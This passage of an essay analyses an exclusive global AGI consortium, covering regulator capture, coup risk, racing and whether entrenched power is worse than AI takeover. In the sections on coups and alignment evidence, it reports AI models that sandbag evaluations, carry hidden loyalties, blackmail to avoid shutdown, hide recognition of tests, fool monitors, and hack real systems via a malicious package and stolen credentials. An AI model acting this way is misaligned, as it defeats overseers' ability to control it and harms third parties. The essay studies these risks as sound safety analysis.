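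Exclusivity would also change the argument for secrecy. Anthropic wants to avoid disclosing details that would help its competitors. The consortium would have no lawful competitors, but it could argue that disclosing anything that might speed up outsiders would undermine the ban. Overseers would find this harder to reject than a claim of commercial confidentiality, because the treaty's purpose would be to prevent outsiders from advancing.

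### Why the consortium might withhold a finding of success

Once the overseers accepted that alignment was solved, the case for the monopoly would end. The consortium's managers would lose their special claim on chips and money, and member governments would lose their advantage over non-member states. They would lose much less from a verdict of "not solved yet". Carpenter and Moss (2013) describe critics' complaint that companies that capture their regulators can use state power against rivals. If the consortium captured its overseers, it could use their safety verdicts in the same way.

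Nobody has observed this behaviour in frontier AI, because nobody has held such a monopoly. But the incentive is clear, and managers could act on it without lying. They could postpone the decisive experiment and give its computing time to other work, or classify a successful method as a security risk on the grounds that it revealed how the models worked. They could also report every remaining anomaly, since a complex system always has some.

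The easiest way for the consortium to capture its overseers would be to keep training more capable models. Suppose researchers find a method that reliably aligns the current model. By the time the overseers have reviewed the method, the consortium has trained a more capable model on which nobody has tested it. If the exit standard requires proof that the method works on the most capable system in existence, the consortium can extend its monopoly indefinitely this way.

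Outsiders would also find it harder to expose a consortium that hid its success at alignment than one that falsely claimed success. One clear example of a model deceiving its operators is enough to refute a claim that the model is safe, but refuting a claim that it is still unsafe would require showing that it behaves well across a huge range of situations, which takes full access. A whistleblower who announced that alignment was solved would also be asking governments to take an enormous risk on one person's word.

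However, scientists like to publish, and whoever solved alignment would become famous. A secret known to hundreds of researchers would probably come out within a few years. A finding might stay secret longer if it were split between teams, or if AI systems made it and only a few managers saw it.

### Pressure to declare success early

Other people would push for the opposite verdict. Some member states would be impatient for medicines and economic growth. Others would have companies that the treaty had barred from frontier development. Researchers who had spent ten years on a method would want to believe it worked.

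Under MAGIC's rules, the consortium would have to stop building if it could not prove its systems safe. It would therefore benefit from an overseer that was lenient in judging whether it could train the next model and strict in judging whether anyone else could, and a captured overseer might be both.

A difference between the two judgements would not prove bad faith. A slow and expensive alignment method might be good enough for a single secure laboratory but useless to companies in a race. Because this is a legitimate reason to let the consortium continue while keeping others out, it would also make a good excuse for anyone acting in bad faith.

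It is tempting to hope that the two pressures would cancel out. In fact they would make either verdict less informative. Suppose that states begin by thinking it equally likely that alignment is solved or unsolved. Let *c* be the chance that the consortium conceals a real solution, and *f* the chance that it announces a false one. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(solved, after a verdict of "not solved") = *c* / (*c* + 1 − *f*)

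P(solved, after a verdict of "solved") = (1 − *c*) / (1 − *c* + *f*)

The table uses invented values of 60% for concealment and 30% for false announcements.

| Pressure on the verdict | Chance that alignment is solved after "not solved" | Chance that alignment is solved after "solved" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| To conceal success | 38% | 100% |
| To announce early | 0% | 77% |
| Both, with outsiders unable to tell which prevailed | 46% | 57% |

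In the last row, the states' estimate started at 50% and barely changed, whichever verdict they heard. If they knew that only one pressure was at work, they could still trust one of the two verdicts completely. A consortium with quarrelling factions might look healthier than a disciplined one but give the world less information.

### How AI could help a small group take over

A captured overseer would be bad even if the consortium only wanted to keep its privileges, but much worse if a group inside wanted to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) examines how a few people, or even one, could use AI that surpasses top human experts to take over a state. It identifies three risk factors: exclusive access to powerful capabilities, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and AI workforces openly loyal to a leader.

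The consortium's monopoly directly worsens the first of these, exclusive access. Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher if a single project develops frontier AI, because no one else has comparable help with weapons, hacking or political strategy. Access may also narrow within the project. Researchers need powerful models for their work today, but once AI does the research, perhaps only senior leaders will need them. Those leaders could hide their progress by instructing a model to do badly on its evaluations. If there were several developers at the frontier, a suspiciously weak result would at least stand out against the others.

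A large membership could limit this factor if many members had the same access as the project's leaders. In the MAGIC design, most would not, because only a few states would take part in the most advanced research.

An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its institution while secretly working for somebody else. In April 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to build one into a prominent model unnoticed, because the deception was basic and the work took many people. Automated research would remove the need for many people. A chief executive could tell obedient AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and each generation could pass the loyalty on, eventually to systems bought by an army.

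Auditors can test AI systems for hidden loyalties, but Forethought warns that they may fail to find them if their own AI is much weaker than the developer's or if they cannot see enough of the training data. Auditors of an exclusive consortium would almost certainly have much weaker AI. An exclusive consortium also rules out one of Forethought's main safeguards, which is for armies to develop their systems with AI from several independent projects. If all the member states bought from the consortium, the same hidden loyalty could end up in all their armies' systems.

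A large membership could make hidden loyalties either less or more likely. Inspectors from several countries would make tampering harder if they could examine the code and data. But more governments would also have people close enough to tamper. Forethought thinks leaders of AI projects are the most likely culprits, but it also lists government officials and foreign adversaries.

A wide membership helps most against AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader. In a single country, a president can argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief. No similar argument would persuade France or China to accept systems that obeyed an American director, and every member could read the written rule about whose orders the systems follow. Members could more easily agree on systems that obeyed the governing board. That would stop a director from seizing power alone, but it would not protect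 the rest of the world from the board.

### Staff who cannot refuse

Leaders need people to carry out their orders. Forethought regards people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. A director who wanted to bury a safety result today would need researchers to drop it, engineers to alter records and managers to mislead inspectors. Any of them might refuse, resign or call a journalist.

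A plan is much more likely to stay secret if few people know about it. If each person who knew had an independent 5% chance of exposing it, a plan that needed fifty people would stay secret about 8% of the time. If AI systems did most of the work and only five people knew, it would stay secret about 77% of the time. Real colleagues share loyalties and fears, so their choices are not independent, and fifty insiders give less protection than this calculation implies. A small group that a leader has picked for loyalty gives even less protection.

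Forethought's fictional Project Prometheus shows how the change could happen. In 2030 the US government puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge of all frontier AI development. He gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, apparently for efficiency. Later, fearing that the Pentagon will misuse his technology, he orders his AI workforce to make all future systems secretly loyal to him. By then no human researchers are left to object. The project is also so far ahead that no outside organisation can detect the secret loyalty, and the army deploys the systems.

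The replacement has not gone nearly as far in reality. Brinsa notes that METR's account is still mainly about AI helping people do research, although staff at Anthropic described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training.

AI staff need not be worse than people in this respect. Forethought recommends training them to obey the law and to refuse to insert hidden loyalties. A system that reliably did so might be a better safeguard than an employee who needs the salary and answers to a boss. But the consortium would do the training, and a leader who planned to abuse power would have a strong incentive to interfere with it. Unless the overseers could check the training themselves, they could not rely on AI staff to refuse such a leader's orders.

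### Would rival governments watch one another?

A consortium that included the United States and China would contain two governments with strong reasons to suspect each other. If Chinese inspectors found that American officials could secretly command the consortium's systems, China would be unlikely to keep quiet. Capture theory allows for a similar check. Stigler observed that politics gives powerful outsiders a say in an industry's decisions, which was why American railways could not simply abandon unprofitable lines. Forethought also hopes that powerful actors can keep one another in check, and it recommends international cooperation in AI development. Mutual suspicion is the best reason to prefer a consortium to a national project, and it would probably prevent the cruder kinds of takeover.

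However, rivals mostly watch for cheating that harms them. All the members would benefit from keeping non-members out, and they might act as a cartel on that question, while the non-members who lost out would have no say. American oil refiners competed with one another but shared an interest in import quotas. The smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms had more influence in politics than in the market. A consortium could keep its smaller members content in the same way, by giving them more benefits than their contributions would earn.

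A government that found evidence of abuse might not publish it either. It could trade its silence for more computing time or a senior post, whereas exposing the abuse might bring down a consortium it was profiting from. If only two or three governments in the oversight body could see the advanced research, a few such bargains would be enough to silence everyone who knew.

Governments would also need a way to see what the consortium was doing. Their suspicion would not help if their experts could not detect a hidden loyalty, and experts who all used the consortium's models might all miss the same thing. Each government's best source would be its own citizens on the consortium's staff, who could hear gossip, notice odd requests and report home. As AI systems replaced these employees, governments would come to rely on reports written by those systems. Mutual watching would therefore become less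 effective as the consortium's lead grew and a takeover became easier.

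## How exclusivity changes the risk of misalignment

The dangers of an exclusive consortium are worth accepting only if the monopoly makes a misalignment catastrophe less likely. It probably would, by reducing racing between developers and leaving fewer places where someone could make a fatal mistake. The size of the benefit is much less certain. A monopoly also removes the competitors who check one another's work, and the safety it provides may not outlast the ban.

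### Less racing and more time to pause

Developers can build AGI faster if they ignore safety, so a race favours whoever cares about safety least. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them controlled by people who dismissed safety concerns. A race also takes time and money away from alignment research and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research.

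Officials in a race might, without being reckless, tolerate even a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Suppose a year of extra testing would make a new system safe but give a rival a 50% chance of winning the race, and the government considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as an AI takeover. Waiting is then as bad as a 20% chance of takeover, so the government would rather launch the system now if the risk of takeover is below 20%. The rival makes the same calculation. Without a rival, waiting would only delay new medicines and economic growth by a year, so a far smaller risk would justify the extra testing.

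Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, argues that a pause is most useful between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first threatens humanity's survival and safety work is particularly valuable. A company with a competitor three months behind can pause for about three months before it loses its lead, while a consortium could pause for years if the ban held.

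The ban would hold that long only if the treaty kept lowering its compute ceiling, as MAGIC proposes. Some racing could also continue inside the consortium, between teams that want their own design to become the next flagship model.

### Fewer chances of a fatal mistake

Suppose each of *n* developers has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, and that their failures are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

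P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 2%, the risk is 2% with one developer and about 18% with ten. It rises because each developer adds its own 2% risk, even if none is unusually careless.

Developers who train their systems in similar ways may fail for the same reason, though, and then their failures are not independent. Let *s* be the chance that the common method has a fatal flaw, which would affect everyone who uses it, and *u* the chance that a developer makes a fatal mistake of its own. The total becomes:

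P = 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*)^*n*

The table keeps each developer's own risk at 2% and varies how much of it comes from the shared flaw.

| Developers | All mistakes independent | About half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 11% | 2% |

If all the risk is shared, closing nine of the ten developers does not reduce it, because the tenth has the same flaw. The risk is probably only partly shared. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier Anthropic research which found that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. That suggests some common weakness. *Returning to ARC*, a post about alignment research, predicts that methods for preventing malicious behaviour will stop working once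 people cannot recognise such behaviour even when somebody points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, but the point of failure "seems highly correlated across different methods".

The 2% would also depend on the arrangement. If racing doubled it to 4%, ten independent developers would have a combined risk of about a third. If losing outside critics made the consortium more careless, its own risk would rise above 2%, but it would have to exceed 18% to match ten independent developers at 2% each. A consortium that trained ten generations of models, each with an independent 2% risk, would also reach 18%. Exclusivity therefore reduces this risk much more if the consortium builds few dangerous systems than if it uses its freedom from competition to build one after another.

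All these figures assume that a single failure anywhere is fatal. If well-aligned systems could contain a rogue one, having several developers might be an advantage. If five developers each had an independent 30% chance of solving alignment, there would be an 83% chance that at least one succeeded. That developer could share its method or use its AI to find flaws in the others' systems. Containment seems plausible while AI systems are no more capable than the people and programs watching them. It is much harder to rely on when a superhuman system could design a pandemic or take over critical computers within days, and the ban is mainly about such systems.

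### One Western project or several

The most detailed comparison of centralised and competitive development is Hadshar and Davidson's, updated in March 2025. They compare a single Western AGI project with several, and China remains a competitor in both cases, so their conclusions need some adjustment before they apply to a global monopoly.

Hadshar and Davidson expect that having one project would reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by a lot. With several projects, governments could still use regulation to keep them from cutting corners, and companies might also compete to look safer. The case for centralising is stronger at the global level, because no world government can regulate competing countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* likewise notes that regulation is hard to use against a race to the bottom that crosses national borders.

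It is unclear whether centralising Western AGI development would reduce the misalignment risk from racing with China. Pooling Western chips would speed up the American project, and a larger lead might allow it to slow down later. But China might pool its own resources in response or try to slow the Americans, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and reduced innovation could also slow the American project. And if politicians had created it to beat China, they would find it harder to justify a pause at the crucial time. These doubts apply to a consortium that excludes China. If China is a full member and accepts the ban at home, most of them disappear, and the monopoly reduces the risk of misalignment much more than a Western project could.

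**Security.** A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards and may start a new race. A single project has fewer security systems that can fail, more money to spend on them and better access to government expertise. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the private sector may be unable to protect very powerful AI. But Hadshar and Davidson observe that a single project would attract earlier and more serious attacks, and that a very large one would have many employees and buildings to protect. Governments could also secure several companies. Hadshar and Davidson think centralisation is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the most skill and would have an even stronger motive to steal the weights.

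A global consortium changes who is likely to steal the model's weights. A member government would have its own citizens on the staff and might not need to break in. It would have less reason to steal if it already received a fair share of the benefits, but a government that expected the consortium to collapse would want a copy beforehand. A successful theft would also be worse than one from a company today, because the consortium would then have a rival and lose much of its freedom to pause.

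**Concentration of power** is the deciding factor in the paper's verdict. A single project would have more resources than any competitor has now and closer ties to the US government. The rest of the world would have worse access to advanced AI, and fewer outside experts could expose malpractice. The paper discusses market mechanisms and other safeguards, but considers them easier to reverse than competition. A consortium helps by spreading formal control over more governments, but it also removes the competing Chinese project that would still exist in the Western case.

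Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They doubt that it would significantly reduce the risk of AI takeover, partly because they expect the race with China to intensify.

That verdict does not carry over to a consortium that includes China, because both the benefit and the concentration of power would be larger than in their comparison. The verdict also depends on their view of how likely misalignment is. They put the risk of a catastrophe from it below 10%, lower than many others do, and say that they have not modelled the trade-off between the two dangers. Suppose a monopoly cut the risk of misalignment by a third and added five percentage points of entrenchment risk. The cut would be three points for someone who started with a 9% risk of misalignment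 and ten points for someone who started with 30%. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the first person would oppose the monopoly and the second would favour it, even if they agreed on every factor above.

Another of their conclusions does apply here. They believe the choice between one project and several matters much less than whether either is done well or badly. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* partly agrees, saying that a careless or insecure central project could damage national security more than the status quo does.

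### How good the alignment evidence was in late 2026

A monopoly that gives alignment researchers more time is more valuable if they use that time well. By late 2026 developers had become fairly good at correcting the bad behaviour they tested for, but they were much less able to show that a model would behave well in situations nobody had tested.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports some of the most encouraging results. The company had its model Claude train other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten categories of alignment failure, such as violating people's privacy. Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and tested them, and it improved scores in all ten categories without making the models less capable. If this works on harder problems, a consortium with plenty of chips could do far more alignment research than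 human staff could.

Better benchmark scores can be misleading. Kutasov and colleagues tested models with honeypots, fictional situations that give an AI a chance to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing very similar temptations. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

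The researchers then trained the model instead on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. This worked as well as the largest set of honeypot examples with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model did better on a broader automated audit. Training directly on the honeypots had mostly improved results on the tests themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

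So some alignment training does generalise, and teaching principles seems to work better than drilling a model on test cases, but this is still a long way from a solution. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and that they cannot rule out catastrophic behaviour in situations their tests miss. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

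#### Models that recognise tests

A good test result is weak evidence if the model behaves well because it has noticed the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment evaluations, but according to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, it had also become far better at recognising when it was being tested. Reading a model's written reasoning does not always reveal this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Anthropic used it on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model had recognised a test without saying so.

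Written reasoning is also becoming less useful for monitoring models as they improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that inspect a model's internals may make up for the loss if they improve quickly enough.

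#### Failures outside the laboratory

Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database.

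The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. Anthropic first believed these statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It then reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it did not meaningfully change its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. After these reruns, Anthropic changed its view and now considers the incidents misalignment, specifically recklessness and biased reasoning.

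These failures were narrow. The models pursued only the tasks they had received, and Anthropic found no attempts to hide evidence or evade oversight. But its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, which matters more for an exit standard. In a later simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, which is real progress but leaves the problem far from solved.

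Experts still disagree about how aligned present models are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) called most of them "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future systems. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that play down problems in their work and sometimes convince reviewers that unfinished work is finished. An honest panel with full access could not certify that alignment was solved on evidence like this.

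### What a monopoly would do to that evidence

Much of this evidence comes from companies and outside researchers who test similar ideas independently. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about good AI behaviour made Claude models more aligned, and that the improvement survived later reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results for a related method. The effects of training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after later reasoning training, and models trained on documents about aligned AI scored roughly the same on realistic tests as models trained on documents about misaligned AI.

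The two companies used different models and documents, so OpenAI's result does not refute Anthropic's, but it is a reason not to assume that the method works everywhere. Under exclusivity, the consortium might have run only one of these experiments, and nobody else would have had a frontier model on which to try the other.

Competition encourages such checks. Hadshar and Davidson note that companies have reasons to examine competitors' systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. The last incentive is probably weak, because customers can easily see that an assistant writes bad code but not that it would betray its operators in a rare emergency. A consortium could replace some of this scrutiny with competing internal teams, but the same managers would control the teams' budgets and decide what they could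 publish.

Secrecy would make the loss worse. Anthropic published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could analyse it, and agreed to give METR wide access to records and employees for an independent investigation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and versions of their tool for popular open models. A consortium with the security of a nuclear weapons programme would find it hard to do any of this. It could still publish findings about its failures while keeping the weights secret to prevent theft. If it kept the failures secret too, outsiders couldn't find out why they happened.

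The effect of bureaucracy is less clear. Approvals give safety researchers more time if they delay the training of more powerful models. But if they also delay safety experiments, a solution takes longer to find, and the world faces the risk of entrenchment in the meantime.

A single developer could also spread one undetected flaw to every system it supplied. Hospitals, power grids and armies around the world might all depend on models with the same mistake in their training, and the AI systems monitoring those models might share it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or serious recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded them that its surroundings were simulated. Another developer's monitors might have missed it too, but a customer who can choose between developers can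 at least try them.

### Why every developer has to adopt the solution

Suppose the consortium does solve alignment and the treaty lets others back in. The discovery protects the world only if the new developers use it. In the earlier example of ten independent developers, each with a 2% risk, suppose the new method cuts each developer's risk to 0.1%.

If all ten adopt it, their combined risk falls from 18% to about 1%. If eight adopt it and two carry on as before, the combined risk is nearly 5%, mostly from those two. If the two also rush to catch up and each runs a 10% risk, the combined risk is about 20%, higher than before anyone had solved alignment.

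A developer might refuse to use the consortium's method because the method is slow or expensive, or because the developer distrusts instructions from a former monopolist. It might also apply the method incorrectly. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied an intermediate stage of training in which a model reads documents about the values it should have. They found that two models given different documents could end up with different values even if their later alignment training was identical. A company that copied only the final stage of the consortium's method could therefore get a different result. Kutasov and colleagues hope that other companies can use their techniques, but warn that those companies' models may respond differently and that undocumented details may matter.

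The consortium might have to give other developers its complete training method, or even a finished model, to be confident that they could reproduce its success at alignment. That would also give them much of its capability. If the ban had kept everyone else away from frontier models, nobody could have tested beforehand whether the method worked on systems the consortium had not built. The consortium could use its own AI to police developers who refused to adopt the method, but it would then keep much of the power that ending its monopoly was supposed to take away.

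## Whether entrenched power would be as bad as misaligned AI

Suppose another year of exclusivity would lower the risk of a misalignment catastrophe by one percentage point and raise the risk of entrenched power by two. The extra year is worth having only if entrenchment is less than half as bad as misalignment. States therefore have to estimate severity, meaning how bad each outcome would be if it happened, as well as probability. Let *r* be the severity of entrenchment divided by the severity of a misalignment catastrophe. The extra year reduces expected harm if:

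reduction in misalignment risk > *r* × increase in entrenchment risk

People comparing the two dangers often confuse severity with probability. For example, the claim that no dictator could control a superintelligence is about how likely entrenchment is, but life under a dictator who did control one could still be terrible.

### Whether anyone could rule through an AI they cannot align

The best reason to put misalignment first is that a would-be ruler needs an obedient AI. Suppose the consortium's director tells a superintelligent system to keep the member states at peace. If the system follows his words literally, it might confine everyone to their homes. If it tries to follow his intent, it has to guess how he would weigh peace against liberty and trade in thousands of cases he has never considered, and his answers might change with the wording of the question. The system could also be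 persuasive enough to talk him into wanting whatever was easiest to deliver. Even a small error about his wishes could destroy most of what he cares about, and he would then lose control along with everyone else. On this view, building an obedient superintelligence takes nearly as much alignment work as building a safe one, so who controls it matters only if that work succeeds.

This is a strong argument against the idea that a reckless director could seize the world with the first superintelligence. It is weaker against the idea that a group could consolidate its position slowly, using human-level systems whose work people can still check. It also gets weaker as alignment research succeeds.

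In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine how progress on alignment could make the people in charge more dangerous. An aligned AI pursues the goals of some person or group, which the paper calls the alignment target. If the target were everyone whose interests matter morally, the AI would take all of those interests into account. If the target is the consortium's board, the AI gives weight to other people's interests only where the board does.

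A broad target would not be enough, because whoever can retrain a model can change its target. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Different raters with different instructions would produce a different model. Representation engineering alters a model's internal activity directly, for example to make the model more honest or less inclined to seek power, and an engineer can use the same method to make it less honest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also note that a small amount of further training can overwrite earlier safety training.

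Corrigibility, the property of accepting outside correction, shows the conflict most clearly. A corrigible system lets its developers fix a mistake in its goals, which lowers the risk of misalignment, but it also lets a faction that has captured the controls give it any goal. A system that firmly resisted such changes would be harder for the faction to redirect, but nobody could repair it if its original goals were wrong.

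Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment techniques probably raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they looked at only a few techniques and call the matter speculative. They have more confidence in social measures, such as less racing and mandatory outside risk assessments, which they expect to reduce the risks of both misuse and misalignment. An exclusive consortium reduces racing, but it does so by putting powerful AI into few hands, which they consider a crucial factor in catastrophic misuse.

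### Lives lost

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a misaligned AI that took control would, on average, kill about half of the people alive, or some four billion. He thinks extinction is unlikely and puts its chance at about 25%. Another writer estimates expected deaths at about 89%. Both are predicting the behaviour of systems that nobody has built, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative.

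An entrenched human regime might kill nobody, or it might kill on a scale similar to misaligned AI. In her 80,000 Hours profile, Rose Hadshar gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. The same share of today's world population would be about two billion people. Past tyrants also needed farmers, soldiers and taxpayers, whereas a ruler with an AI workforce could manage without them.

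In the LessWrong comments on Tom Davidson's essay *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, readers argued about how far such a ruler might go. One thought it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone without loss. Another replied that once people are physically comfortable, most of what they want comes from other people, whether love or fear, so even a cruel ruler would want subjects. The first answered that AI companions might satisfy those wants just as well.

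Most rulers would probably want their subjects alive, and few people want humanity dead. Entrenchment would therefore probably cause fewer deaths in expectation than misaligned AI, but the worst human regimes could kill more people than the milder AI takeovers.

### Whether the survivors could undo it

Extinction rules out every later improvement. People living under a terrible regime still have some chance that they or their descendants will see a better one, as a commenter on Davidson's essay points out.

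That chance could be very small. A loyal AI army would put down any rebellion, and Hadshar adds that strikers would have no labour to withhold if AI did all the work. Foreign powers might not help either. She suggests that AI could let states make permanently binding commitments, and a regime could then use threats to make other states promise to recognise it forever.

Entrenched rulers can still give up their power, even though by definition nobody else can take it from them. A council that dominates the world could vote to hold elections, and a dictator could have a change of heart or choose a kinder successor. A misaligned AI is less likely to give way, because it has a reason to protect its goals from change. If its goals changed, it would no longer pursue the original ones. If some people survived under such an AI but had no power, they would have even less hope of persuading it than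 subjects have of persuading a dictator.

Entrenched power is somewhat easier to reverse than misaligned AI. That advantage would mostly disappear if the rulers locked in their power by handing enforcement to AI systems that preserved the rulers' present values.

### Whether a person or an AI would rule worse

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson asks which takeover would be worse if it happened. He first compares averages, and expects the average AI system to live up to human moral standards better than the average person. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life often still does. AI developers try to reward only good behaviour, and they can monitor a model far more closely than society can monitor a person.

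However, neither an average AI system nor an average person would seize power. Davidson illustrates the difference with two overlapping curves. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that scores for moral character follow a normal distribution and that only those who score below −2 are willing to take over.

| | Average score | Standard deviation | Average score of those willing to take over |
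|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 1 | −2.4 |
| AI systems | 1 | 3 | −3.6 |

In this example, AI systems are better than people on average, but their values vary so much more that the AI systems that take over are worse than the people who do.

Davidson thinks this picture is too harsh on AI. Whether a system seizes power depends mainly on how cooperative and open to correction it is, and only partly on its long-term goals. A takeover would show that training in cooperation had failed, but training in good values might still have partly worked. People who seize power are more likely than others to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. They may also be sadistic or vengeful, which seems less likely in an AI, and they are more prone to disastrous blunders. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad.

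Davidson's argument relies on AI values being fairly good. He says the main threat to this is that developers increasingly train models on long tasks with automatic scoring, which rewards success and efficiency rather than kindness. In the comments, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agrees with Davidson's reasoning if alignment is easy, but thinks it would probably fail with much more training of this kind. Another commenter points out that trained systems often learn goals their developers never intended. In one case, a model meant to spot tumours in medical photographs learned to spot the measuring rulers instead. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence that had learned the wrong goal in this way would value anything people recognise as good.

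Davidson wrote in early 2025, before Anthropic found reckless behaviour in its Claude models in 2026. That finding is a reason to give his optimism about AI values less weight, but his essay is still a good reason not to assume that every human regime would be better than every AI takeover.

The timing of an exit also affects the comparison. One commenter observes that the AI takeover to consider is one in a world that only just failed to solve alignment. If the consortium had worked on the problem for ten years before opening, a system that escaped control afterwards might have kept many of the values its developers intended. The longer research had gone well, the less likely it would be that an opening was premature, and the less severe a premature opening would be. The research would not help if the new developers ignored the consortium's methods.

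### Whether secure power would improve a ruler

In 2026 two writers on AI safety debated what would happen if one person or a few people controlled an obedient superintelligence. They exchanged and revised their statements for about a month and still disagreed at the end.

The pessimist argued from history that subjects usually fare worse as their rulers become more powerful and less accountable. King Leopold II treated Belgians well but ran a horrific regime in the Congo, and since he was the same man in both places, the difference lay in how little power the Congolese had over him. People might suffer even if an AI-assisted ruler had no need to exploit their labour. The early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans, and it still drove them off their land. Even a well-meaning ruler could impose a religion or an ideology on everybody. A wise AI adviser would be no safeguard,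 because rulers would insist on one that agreed with them, and years of flattery might make other people seem less real to them.

The optimist replied that no ruler in history has been secure. Kings who lost power often lost their lives and their families, so they had strong reasons to be brutal. They also competed for wealth and heard lies from frightened officials. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have nothing to fear, could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing, and could always ask it for the truth. Most people wish others more good than harm, the optimist argued, and over decades or centuries of safety and reflection they would become better. He put the chance of good to very good outcomes at 90 to 99%, and the chance of a truly horrible one at 1 to 10%.

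#### The historical evidence

The optimist's examples support part of his case. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and did so by slaughtering so many animals that he crippled production for years. Mao's campaign against sparrows also came from incompetence rather than malice. Leopold's men committed their atrocities for rubber. A ruler with unlimited wealth and perfect information would have no need to repeat any of this.

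But a person who no longer has a reason to be cruel will not necessarily be kind. The optimist's longest example, serfdom in imperial Russia, shows how little evidence there is on this point. He describes the nobles as mostly selfish rather than sadistic, and infers that they would have been generous if generosity had required little sacrifice. He says that everything he knows about the period comes from asking AI models. Even if his description is accurate, the nobles competed for wealth and status and lived under more powerful nobles, so we cannot infer from their behaviour how someone with no rivals would act.

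The same difficulty weakens the pessimist's case. Nobody has ever held absolute power with complete security, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a success rate. The figure of 90 to 99% is one person's judgement, and he admits he is very uncertain about it.

#### The psychological evidence

The optimist relies on the general finding that people's behaviour depends heavily on their circumstances, but acknowledges that this supports his thesis only indirectly. The finding would have to hold for people who know that nobody can ever remove them from power, and no experiment can put volunteers in that position.

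Physical safety also doesn't remove every anxiety. Many rich and healthy people worry constantly about what others think of them. A ruler with the same worry might censor critics or reshape schools and newspapers to stay admired. The optimist accepts this as a real concern but considers it much milder than the fear of being overthrown and killed.

His argument also depends on the ruler choosing to hear the truth. He thinks a highly capable AI would flatter its owner only if asked to, and that people rarely deceive themselves so deliberately. Yet he concedes that leaders attract flatterers and avoid people who raise painful questions. A ruler could impulsively tell the AI to flatter, and so lose its honest advice as a source of improvement.

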